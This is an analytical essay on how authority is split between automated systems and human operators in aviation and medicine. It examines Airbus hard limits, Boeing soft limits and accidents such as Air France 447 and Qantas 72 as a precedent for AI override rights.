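# Machine and Operator Authority in Aviation and Medicine as a Precedent for AI Override Rights

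## Who decides when the machine and its operator disagree

Aircraft and hospitals have used automation for decades, and much of it does its narrow job better than the skilled people who work with it. Pilots, doctors and nurses are still accountable for the result. Manufacturers, regulators and hospitals have therefore had to decide who has authority, which here means the power to determine what finally happens when the machine and the operator disagree.

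On some airliners of around 1990, the electronic engine controllers cut an engine to idle if they detected it turning too fast. They did this even if no other engine was running, and the pilots could not disable the function. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum on cockpit design, called the feature "potentially insubordinate automation". An engine that overspeeds may break apart, so the controller would usually be right. But a pilot who had already lost the other engines would probably rather risk the damage and keep the power.

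### Four arrangements of authority

Designers have divided authority in roughly four ways. In the mildest, usually called decision support, software advises a clinician and leaves the decision to them. For example, a program reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of a heart's electrical activity, and prints a diagnosis, which the doctor can ignore without any effort.

A machine can also warn the operator but allow an override, which is any act by which the operator sets aside what the machine advises, blocks or does. For example, a hospital infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate, may require the nurse to confirm an unusually high dose. This is a soft limit, a bound the operator can exceed after a warning, a confirmation or some extra effort. The operator now has to act to get past the limit, and the arrangement works only while people still read the warnings. Every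 nuisance activation (a warning or intervention when nobody needed one) makes that less likely. The decline in attention that follows many irrelevant warnings is called alert fatigue.

Other machines, such as autopilots and some insulin pumps, act by themselves until someone switches them off. They are closed-loop systems, which measure a quantity and adjust their own output in response, without a human command at each step. The pump, for example, reads a glucose sensor and changes the dose every few minutes. With these machines, the operator's doing nothing counts as consent. To override one, the operator must notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and reach the switch, and the machine keeps acting in the meantime.

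The last group is machines whose actions the operator cannot stop in normal use, like the engine controller. The best-known case is flight-envelope protection, a set of flight-control functions that keep an aircraft within fixed bounds of speed, attitude (its pitch and bank), load and angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air; above a critical value, the wing stalls and loses lift. A hard limit is a bound the operator cannot exceed while the system is in its normal mode.

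On a modern Airbus, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which turn them into movements of the control surfaces according to a rule called a control law. Airbus has a normal, an alternate and a direct law, each with fewer protections than the one before, and the computers drop to a lesser law when they detect certain failures. The pilot therefore regains authority when the computers detect a fault, which may be some time after it occurs, or never.

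### Two ways to be wrong

The operator can make two errors: overriding the machine when it is right, and leaving it alone when it is wrong.

| | Operator overrides | Operator does not override |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | False override | The right action stands |
| Machine is wrong | The operator catches the error | Missed override |

A false override is overriding a machine that was right, and a missed override is failing to override one that was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how people measure these errors, uses much the same distinction for AI advice, with "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice and "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice. A common cause of missed overrides is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag.

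When an operator and a machine disagree, the operator doesn't know at the time which of them is right. A rule that reduces one error, such as overriding a correct machine, therefore tends to increase the other, deferring to a wrong one. If a hospital makes overriding harder, its staff will override less often both when the machine is right and when it is wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks that included spotting skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy and detecting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time and disagreed with the person's first judgment in about a third of cases. People who saw the AI's advice adopted it in only 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. The researchers compared this with a procedure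 in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong.

Multiplying these averages gives a rough count of errors per 1,000 cases, for the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed. The last two rows are simple extremes for comparison.

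| Who prevails in a disagreement | False overrides | Missed overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, after seeing the AI's advice | 139 | 26 | 165 |
| A second person who has not seen it | 61 | 69 | 130 |
| Always the AI | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Always the first person | 210 | 0 | 210 |

No row is best in both columns. The figures are rounded averages over very different tasks, so the tie between the second and third rows means little, but the overall pattern is clear enough. In roughly another 100 cases, the person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, so no rule about who prevails can help there.

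Operators can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling good advice from bad, which Berger and colleagues concluded people do poorly. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help, as expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with advice alone. The tiebreaker required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A clinic might be able to arrange that, but a cockpit crew with only seconds to decide cannot.

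Designers face the same tradeoff when they set an alarm's threshold. Suppose a hazard occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of hazards but also sounds on 2% of safe flights. It will give about twenty false alarms for every true one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a 2007 paper on cockpit traffic displays, explains that the rarer the hazard, the more false alarms a designer must accept to keep misses low, and that operators who hear too many begin to ignore the true ones. An alarm set to miss nothing can therefore lead to false overrides.

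Following a machine when it is wrong and ignoring it when it is right are seldom equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gives priority to preventing over-reliance, because someone who acts on a wrong answer may give a wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. That reasoning holds when there is a safe alternative, but a pilot who ignores a correct warning of high ground ahead has none.

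### The older theory

Engineers began by placing these arrangements on a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater vehicles that a person steers from a distance. At level 1 the human does the whole job. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the human may or may not carry out. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time. From level 7 upwards it acts on its own, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports. At level 10 it decides everything and doesn't have to tell the human anything.

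People still use the scale, but it is an awkward guide to authority because how much of a job the machine does is a separate matter from who prevails in a dispute. A pilot flying by hand in an aircraft with envelope protection does most of the work, which belongs near the bottom of the scale, but cannot overrule the computer at the edge of the envelope.

The levels also do not predict performance in any orderly way. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 experiment, found that people and a computer generating options jointly did significantly worse than either did alone, though a midpoint between the two would be expected to perform somewhere between them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, agree with a fellow researcher who conceded that such models may describe real operators badly.

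*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial process plants that also draws examples from the flight deck, examines what automation does to the operator. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the rest to the operator. Usually that means watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

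Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over is even harder than monitoring. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may send the process into oscillation, and will struggle to tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the correction was clumsy. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over in an emergency has no such time, and needs more than ordinary skill because something has already gone wrong.

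Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor" of an automated system "has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company automated because human judgment was inadequate to the task, it is unclear why human judgment should settle which results to accept.

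Some of Bainbridge's remedies bear on override rights. Automatic systems should fail obviously, rather than compensate for a fault until it is beyond control. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. People who can override a machine will sometimes do so for reasons unrelated to whether it is right, in this case likely including boredom and pride in a skill.

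Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the use of automation as an operator voluntarily switching it on or off, and they classified problems with automation by who causes them. Operators cause misuse by relying on automation too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. They cause disuse by neglecting it, commonly because of false alarms. Designers and managers cause abuse when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on people, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of what the machine does. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not question a faulty navigation system, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

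Misuse, or relying on automation too much, leads operators to miss overrides they should make, while disuse, or relying on it too little, leads them to override the machine when it is right. Abuse, in which designers or managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on operators, can promote both errors, and counting operators' errors will not reveal it.

Billings argued in the memorandum that the pilot should prevail, drawing heavily on guidelines that Wiener and Curry had proposed in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980). The memorandum calls this approach human-centred automation and bases it on responsibility. The pilot bears the final responsibility for the safety of the flight, and US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority to fulfil it, so the pilot must stay in command. That requires the pilot to take an active part, have enough information to do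 so, and be able to monitor the automation, which must behave predictably. Billings also wanted automation to monitor the pilot, and identified human error as the dominant cause of aircraft accidents.

Billings advised designers not to take away a pilot's power to exceed normal operating limits "without truly compelling reasons", and preferred soft limits to hard ones. The evidence was a handful of incidents. In one, a crew avoided a collision by abruptly banking a wide-body airliner to 50 degrees. In several others, crews pulled harder than the permitted load, and nearly all of them recovered the aircraft, though with damage. These incidents show that exceeding a limit can save an aircraft, but not how often a hard limit would have saved one, since Billings did not compare the two.

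*Human-centred automation for ATM*, a 2014 article on air traffic management by Dekker, a former research assistant of Billings, presents the moral side of the argument most plainly. In the 1990s, planners wanted to let aircraft choose their own routes, and accepted that human controllers would then be unable to spot every conflict and would have to rely on automation. Billings objected that the controllers would still take the blame, and that nobody can fairly be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. That principle seems right, but one could satisfy it either by giving the human operator full authority or by moving responsibility to whoever builds or runs the automation. Billings took the pilot's responsibility as given and did not pursue the second option.

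### When the machine is better on average

Disagreements become harder to settle as the machine improves. Suppose the operator answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95 times in 100, and the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. If the machine is right 90 times in 100, the operator is right in about two-thirds of their disagreements. That share falls to about one in six if the machine is right 99 times in 100, and to about one in fifty at 99.9, even though the operator is as accurate as before. The operator can then improve on the machine's answers only in the few cases where the machine fails. An override right is worth having only if the operator can identify those cases often enough, given how much harm each kind of error does.

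It is convenient to assume that human and machine errors are independent, but in practice they can overlap more or less than that assumption implies. A computer with a broken sensor may make an error that any pilot can see by looking out of the window. In diagnosis, the images that mislead the machine may well mislead people too. Berger and colleagues found signs of this, since their tiebreakers did worse than a coin toss on the disagreements where the AI was wrong. Operators also get less practice when automation rarely needs them, and Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training for this reason.

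One response is to let the better performer decide. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the philosophical case, known as the track-record argument. According to this argument, when a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to be right if you replace your own reasoning with its verdict, and mixing in your own view only lowers accuracy. The count per 1,000 cases above gives this some support, because an AI that always prevailed would have made fewer errors than the people it advised. And when a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis, the patient suffers just as much as if the machine had made the error.

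The opposite response is to keep a human who can stop the machine, however good it is. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on autonomous diagnostic systems in sub-Saharan Africa, would require a route to human review before any output takes clinical effect, "regardless of the system's technical performance". *Human-controllable AI* (2025) would limit AI to a supporting role in high-risk work such as surgical robotics. These rules rest on the idea that good average performance does not guarantee a good result for a particular patient or flight. Billings had likewise argued that people can sometimes reason their way through failures that no designer foresaw. The weakness of review before action is that it takes time, which makes it suitable for a diagnosis that can wait a few hours but not for an aircraft stall.

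Lange takes a position between the two, and rejects full deference partly because an opaque machine gives few outward signs of being wrong. In Lange's view, a user should normally defer to a system with a well-established advantage, but should hold back when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user knows something that the system plausibly did not take into account. These are reasonable grounds for an override, and a doctor with a patient's old records on the desk has time to work through them, but a pilot whose aircraft has just pitched down by itself may have only a few seconds.

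## Airbus hard limits and Boeing soft limits

Airbus and Boeing both make airliners whose computers help pilots avoid stalling or overloading the aircraft. An Airbus in its normal mode will not go past its limits however hard the pilot pulls back on the controls, while a Boeing 777 makes the controls heavier and sounds warnings but lets a pilot who pulls hard enough go past them. The two designs have flown side by side since the 1990s, which is a poor test of hard limits against soft ones but the closest civil aviation has.

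### How the Airbus limits work

Cables and hydraulic lines carry the pilot's movements to the control surfaces on a conventional aircraft, but computers and electrical signals do this on a fly-by-wire aircraft, such as a modern Airbus. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, 2006) describes how the computers read the stick, move the surfaces to produce the change of path the pilot wants, and receive measurements of the aircraft's response from sensors. Since every command passes through a computer, engineers can add rules that limit some commands. Airbus did this on the A320, which entered service in 1988.

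In normal law, the pilot pulls or pushes the stick to request a load factor, which is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, measured in g. Steady level flight is 1 g. The pilot moves the stick sideways to request a rate of roll. The computers carry out these requests within set limits. The load limit is 2.5 g. Designers size the structure for that load and add a 50% safety margin, so it should survive about 3.75 g. An Airbus article on envelope protection also lists limits on speed, pitch angle, bank angle and rate of roll.

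Airbus stall protection has two angle-of-attack thresholds. Above the lower one, which Airbus calls alpha prot, the stick controls the angle of attack instead of the load factor. Pulling the stick fully back takes the aircraft to the upper threshold, alpha max, which is below the stall angle. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to alpha prot and stays there. The thresholds vary with weight and flap setting. On the A320 that landed in the Hudson River in 2009, they were 8 and 11 degrees before the crew extended the flaps, and 14.5 and 17.5 degrees afterwards, according to the NTSB (2010), the US accident investigation board.

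A further function, alpha floor, adds engine thrust automatically when the aircraft is low on energy. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can therefore pull the stick fully back and hold it there. The aircraft pitches up to the best angle of attack, retracts its speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. The wing then produces as much lift as it safely can, but the aircraft may still not climb. BEA (2012), the French accident investigation agency, notes in its report on Air France Flight 447 that an aircraft without enough thrust will descend even with the stick fully back, though it will not stall.

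Pilots do not always realise that a protection has taken effect. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) describes an Air France A321 nearing Paris in 2012 with the autopilot on, the automatic thrust off and the engines at idle. Both pilots were looking outside for another aircraft while the speed fell to 26 knots below the lowest selectable speed. The autopilot then disconnected and the protection activated. The captain added power and pulled back on the stick for more than ten seconds to hold altitude. The protection limited the effect of that pull and the aircraft sank 160 feet, but the captain never worked out why. The approved recovery was to push the stick forward, which the captain eventually did for a different reason.

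Nobody was hurt, and the limit probably prevented something worse. But the cockpit had no specific sound for the protection, and the captain thought they were simply flying the aircraft. Operators need to know that a machine has intervened before they can judge whether it should have.

### When the limits disappear

The protections depend on sensors, so the computers give them up when the sensor data become unreliable.

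| Control law | What the stick commands in pitch | Defence against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor, then angle of attack near the limit | Hard limit |
| Alternate | Load factor | Warning only |
| Direct | Position of the control surfaces | Warning only |

On the A330, three units calculate airspeed independently, and the flight computers use the middle value. If one unit strays too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, the computers discard both and switch to a form of alternate law. They also switch if the agreed speed drops by more than 30 knots in one second. The switch is justified because a hard limit that acts on false data can endanger the aircraft, as happened on Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, but it gives pilots full authority when their instruments are least reliable.

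Air France 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, lost its protections in this way on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the controls changed to alternate law. The display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000, losing speed. The other co-pilot called out the change of law and asked for a descent several times. About 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

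In normal law, the computers would have stopped the aircraft short of the stall. In alternate law, the crew had only a stall warning, and it was poorly designed for a stall this deep. When all the measured speeds fall below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silences the warning. The warning therefore stopped after 54 seconds, when the stall was so deep that the readings became invalid. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned.

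BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. As Bainbridge had described, they had to take over in an emergency with a skill they had hardly used. BEA also listed several possible reasons why they ignored the warning, including the difficulty of understanding what alternate law implied. Airbus's training manual presents a full pull on the stick as an instinctive and safe response to danger. That is true in normal law, but in alternate law the same pull can stall the aircraft. BEA did not conclude that the co-pilot was counting on the missing protection, so the accident does not prove that hard limits teach bad habits. But pilots get little practice at staying within a limit that the aircraft nearly always enforces.

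### Boeing's alternative

As a Boeing 777 approaches a limit, the controls need more force, and the crew sees and hears warnings. The pilot can still pull more than 2.5 g, or even 5 g, to avoid hitting a mountain. A single guarded switch also turns off the computers' protections and gives the pilot direct control of the aircraft.

Boeing's stated principle is that "The pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane", as quoted in Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy*, an article for pilots. The article says Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, which include the 787, give pilots the power to override. Boeing departed from the principle with MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the nose down without a pilot's command.

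Airbus and Boeing both hold the pilots ultimately responsible for the safety of the flight, according to Flight Deck Friend. The common summary that Boeing trusts the pilot and Airbus trusts the computer is unfair to both. Airbus engineers write that in normal law the pilot has "full authority within a safe flight envelope". Nearly all flying takes place well inside that envelope, and a typical airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a career. Airbus also counts Boeing's 777 and 787 as aircraft with envelope protection.

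At the edge of the flight envelope, however, the Airbus computers override the pilot, who remains responsible for the outcome. Billings objected to this combination.

### Rogers against Lauber

In 1999, Ron Rogers and John Lauber debated hard and soft limits in Aviation Today, a trade publication. Rogers flew the A320 and ran aircraft evaluation for the Air Line Pilots Association, the main US pilots' union. Lauber headed Airbus's new safety office in Washington.

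Rogers wanted access to the margin between 2.5 g and the load at which the structure might fail. An overload can damage an aircraft, but as Rogers put it, "structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Rogers proposed a sidestick button that would raise the limit from 2.5 g to 3 g with one press and to 3.5 g with a second. Other manufacturers had already provided overrides. On the Douglas MD-90, for example, a pilot could get emergency thrust by pushing the throttles through a stop, and on two regional jets a switch disabled the device that pushes the nose down before a stall. Rogers also pointed out that Airbus had written a special control law for extreme attitudes, which would seem unnecessary if the limits always held.

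Lauber's general answer was that the Airbus design keeps aircraft out of situations where anyone needs more than 2.5 g. Most fatal accidents involved either loss of control or flying a sound aircraft into the ground, and Airbus had designed its limits with both in mind. A pilot escaping from terrain can immediately pull the sidestick all the way back without worrying about a stall or an overload, and loses less height than one who has to find the limit by feel. Lauber conceded that the designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance.

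Lauber objected to the button itself because an extra half g could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". He also objected that airlines would have to train pilots to use it, with no data on which to base the training.

The first objection holds only at low speed. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of airspeed, so an aircraft needs about 1.6 times its level-flight stalling speed to pull 2.5 g and about 1.9 times to pull 3.5 g, ignoring the effects of flying close to the speed of sound. Below 1.6 times the stalling speed, the wing would stall before the load reached 2.5 g, so the angle-of-attack limit stops the pilot first and raising the load limit would have no effect. The button would be dangerous there only if it also relaxed the stall protection, and the proposal as reported was about load. At higher speeds, the button could give the pilot a tighter pull-up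 without a stall.

The training objection is more serious. A pilot would have to recognise within a second or two that 2.5 g was not enough, at loads few airline pilots experience in training. But the same objection applies to the 777, whose pilots can exceed 2.5 g with no better data. Boeing's rising control forces at least let the pilot feel where the limit is, and the pilot does not have to remember to press a button to exceed it.

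Lauber also compared the limits to anti-skid brakes, which stop an aircraft better than a pilot can and which nobody regards as an affront to the pilot's authority. Rogers replied that pilots can switch anti-skid off. Airbus still uses the comparison, now with a car's anti-lock brakes. It suits the stall limit fairly well, because a stalled wing loses lift much as a skidding tyre loses grip. It does not suit the load limit, because a pilot who exceeds it by pulling 3 g at high speed does turn more tightly.

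### Three accidents

Pilots on Rogers's side cited China Airlines Flight 006. In February 1985 the Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when it lost thrust on its outer right engine. The autopilot countered the resulting turn until it reached the limit of its control authority. The aircraft then rolled to the right and fell more than 30,000 feet in about two minutes. Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, lists peak loads of 4.8 g and 5.1 g during the descent. The forces tore away large parts of the tail, but the crew regained control at around 9,000 feet and landed in San Francisco. Only two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

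At a given speed, pulling out of a dive at 2.5 g takes two to three times as much height as at 5 g. A hard limit would have made this recovery slower, and possibly too slow, although the crew had 9,000 feet left. Rogers's button would not have allowed 5 g either, because it stopped at 3.5 g. Lauber replied that an Airbus A340 would not have entered the dive, because its low-speed protection would have stopped the autopilot from holding altitude and let the aircraft descend to keep its speed. That is plausible for this accident, but it does not cover an upset with an external cause, such as the violent wake of another aircraft, which Rogers had also raised.

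The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The captain needed the freedom to pull 5 g only because he had missed an override that was available all along. Using such cases also introduces a bias, because crews who overload an aircraft and survive can be held up as examples, while those who break it apart are recorded as accidents.

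Critics of Airbus more often cite the crash at Habsheim in eastern France on 26 June 1988. An Air France crew flew a newly delivered A320 with 130 passengers over an airfield during an air show. According to Code7700, an aviation safety site, the plan was a slow pass at 100 feet with the landing gear down. The aircraft flew lower than that with its engines at idle and hit trees beyond the runway. Three passengers died.

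The captain, Michel Asseline, rejected the official account of the last few seconds and blamed the aircraft. According to the encyclopedia article *Air France Flight 296Q*, the crew applied full power and Asseline tried to climb, but the elevators did not follow his command because the stall protection had engaged. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the four causes given by the official commission: the very low height, a speed that had fallen until the aircraft reached its maximum possible angle of attack, the engines at idle, and the late application of power.

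These accounts are compatible. The protection may well have held the nose down, but an aircraft already close to its maximum angle of attack has little lift left to gain. Without the limit, the pilot would more likely have stalled into the trees than cleared them. It is more worrying that the protection may have encouraged the flight. Pilots do not normally fly an airliner close to a stall, near the ground, with the engines at idle, and a crew who believe the aircraft cannot stall may be more willing to try.

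US Airways Flight 1549 is better evidence, because investigators could compare the pilot's commands with the aircraft's response. In January 2009, an A320 hit geese and lost thrust in both engines shortly after taking off from New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people survived, five of them with serious injuries. The aircraft was in stall-protection mode from 150 feet down to the water. Over the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the stick all the way back to flare, or raise the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent.

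The aircraft touched down at an angle of attack of 13 to 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 for its configuration. The NTSB found that features of the protection mode had weakened the captain's commands although about 3.5 degrees of margin remained. One of these features damps a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again, which is sensible in ordinary flight but of little use two seconds before touchdown. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account of the accident by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, says that the protection "inhibited the flare".

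It is unclear how much harm this did. The aircraft hit the water descending at 12.5 feet per second, and the impact damaged the rear fuselage and let water in. A softer touchdown might have reduced the damage. However, the NTSB blamed the damage on other factors, including the captain's difficulty in maintaining airspeed. When the NTSB had pilots attempt the ditching in a simulator, the aircraft came down in 11 of 12 usable attempts at a much steeper angle than Airbus had assumed when it certified the A320 for ditching. In the twelfth, an Airbus test pilot succeeded by approaching fast and levelling off just above the water. This suggests that low speed mattered more than the missing degrees of angle of attack.

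The limit also helped the captain, who could pull fully back without any risk of stalling while dealing with dead engines, a river landing and 15 ground-proximity alerts. The NTSB credited the protections with this, and recommended that airlines teach A320 pilots that the aircraft may weaken their commands in this mode. Airbus's training had not covered it, and although the pilots knew about the hard limit at 17.5 degrees, nobody had told them that the computers might limit their commands before that point.

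### The loss-of-control figures

Airbus says that loss-of-control accidents "have been reduced by 89%" for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. If the limits caused even half that reduction, they would have saved far more people than pilots could plausibly have saved by pulling 3 g. But Airbus does not say in the article which aircraft it compared, over what period, or whether it counted accidents per flight.

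A comparison between generations of aircraft also reflects everything else that changed between them. Newer airliners have better displays, more reliable engines and more capable autopilots. Training has changed over the same decades, and the mix of airlines that buy new aircraft differs from the mix flying the oldest ones. These differences must explain some of the fall, but we can't tell how much from the single figure.

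Even if envelope protection fully explained the 89% figure, that would not show that hard limits are better than soft ones. The protected aircraft Airbus names in the same article include the Boeing 777 and 787, whose pilots can override the protection. At most, the figure is evidence that some envelope protection is better than none.

To find out which design is safer, researchers would have to compare accidents per flight for hard-limit and soft-limit airliners of the same generation, flown by similar operators. There may be too few accidents for that. Suppose one fleet had two loss-of-control accidents and another had four over the same number of flights. If the fleets were equally safe, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about two times in three. Researchers would also have to decide how to count Air France 447, because the aircraft had hard limits but they had switched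 off automatically.

### Narrowing the gap

Airbus reports that since 2020 it has been upgrading the A320 and A330 families so that more alerts and protections remain in alternate law. It is also giving them an autopilot, first used on the A350, that can stay engaged through some sensor failures. A backup system, available since 2021, calculates airspeed from the angle of attack, weight and load factor when the normal measurement fails. With these changes, a crew in the position of Air France 447 would have a usable airspeed and might not have to take over at all. Because the machine keeps its authority for longer, safety depends more on its ability to detect when its own data is bad.

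Another approach is to let the pilot feel a hard limit. The NTSB noted that the A320's controls give the pilot no cue when speed or energy is low, and that the captain of Flight 1549, with too much to look at, could easily have missed the marking on the speed scale. Engineers have built experimental motorized sidesticks that stiffen or push back as the aircraft nears a limit. These would warn Airbus pilots, as heavier controls warn Boeing pilots, without letting them exceed the limit. Such a stick would probably have helped the captain of the A321 near Paris, who did not know that a protection was active, but it would not satisfy Rogers, who wanted a way past the limit.

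## Qantas Flight 72 and other cases of flight computers acting on bad data

A hard limit protects an aircraft only if the computers have correct data. On Qantas Flight 72 in 2008 and a Lufthansa flight in 2014, the computers received false angle-of-attack readings and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although neither aircraft was close to one. Both crews knew something was wrong, but for a time they could not stop the computers.

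### Qantas Flight 72

The Airbus A330 left Singapore for Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It had three identical data units, each of which took readings such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack from its own sensors and sent them to the flight computers. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), unit 1 began to send false values about three hours into the flight, at 37,000 feet. The errors were spikes, or brief wrong values among correct ones. The unit's processor had probably labelled some values as the wrong quantity, so that an altitude, for example, might arrive as an angle of attack. The unit also marked the false angles of attack as valid.

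Airbus had planned for a faulty unit by having the flight computers compare three readings of the angle of attack. If the readings agreed, the computers used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed far from the other readings, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, long enough for a single spike to pass. But they treated the next reading after that as valid, as FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, explained. A second spike 1.2 seconds after the first therefore went into the average.

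An A330 usually cruises at an angle of attack of 2 or 3 degrees. If unit 2 correctly reports 2 degrees while unit 1 spikes to 50, their average is 26 degrees, which is above even the stall-warning threshold.

The middle-value rule that the A330 uses for airspeed would have discarded the spike. Airbus probably chose to average sensors 1 and 2 because they are on opposite sides of the fuselage, so their errors roughly cancel when the air meets the aircraft at a slant. Sensors 2 and 3 are on the same side.

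The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the false data began, and the captain took over manually. Stall and overspeed warnings sounded repeatedly. The speed and altitude on the left-hand display were fluctuating, so the captain flew by the other instruments, which were steady.

Two minutes after the first false data, the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before the captain could begin climbing back. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, to 3.5 degrees below the horizon. The stick again had no effect for at least two seconds, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

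The first pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

The pilots could have cut off the bad data. Each unit has a button on the overhead panel that switches off the part supplying air data, and pressing the button for unit 1 would probably have prevented both pitch-downs. They had two minutes to do it, but they received no message that unit 1's air data was wrong. The display showed a fault in the other half of the unit, which tracks the aircraft's position and attitude, and the required action was to switch the captain's attitude display to another source.

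Later in the flight, the airline's engineers on the ground noticed that the fault messages all involved unit 1, but they still recommended switching off one of the flight computers. The crew did so and the false warnings continued, which illustrates that an off switch is of little use to people who cannot tell which component has failed.

By then the danger had probably passed. Three seconds after the second pitch-down began, the computers had switched to alternate law, a control mode without stall protection, and they stayed in it for the rest of the flight. The crew could not be sure the danger was over. They diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and the captain descended cautiously in case the nose dropped again.

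The ATSB found no other case of this flaw causing a pitch-down in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. A single event is weak evidence of the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. The ATSB classed the failure as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" because the flaw was very unlikely to cause anything worse, and concluded that it was rare enough to meet the certification rules.

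That seems a fair judgment of the protection as a whole. Nobody died on Qantas 72, while everyone on Air France 447 died after its computers had turned off their stall protection. Removing the protection because of accidents like Qantas 72 would make sense only if it hardly ever prevented a stall.

The specific flaw is harder to excuse, because two units were reporting the correct angle throughout. The ATSB found that when Airbus designed the software in the early 1990s, its safety assessment did not fully consider what frequent spikes might do. Airbus later rewrote the rule, keeping the average but dropping the 1.2-second memory and adding other checks, according to the ATSB's follow-up record, *Angle or attack processing algorithm*. Qantas had the interim version on all its A330s by November 2009.

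### Lufthansa Flight 1829

On Qantas 72, only one of the three units was wrong. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, the German accident investigation agency, describes the sequence of events.

The sensors stuck at about 4.5 degrees, an ordinary angle for that stage of the climb, and caused no trouble at first. But the angle that triggers the protection gets smaller as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and as the A321 accelerated, it fell to 4.2 degrees, just below the frozen reading. The co-pilot then disconnected the autopilot because the markings on the speed scale looked odd, and the protection engaged and lowered the nose.

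Normally the computers stop lowering the nose when the measured angle falls. In this case the measured angle could not fall, so they continued. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. After about 45 seconds the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The aircraft levelled off at 27,000 feet, having lost about 4,000 feet.

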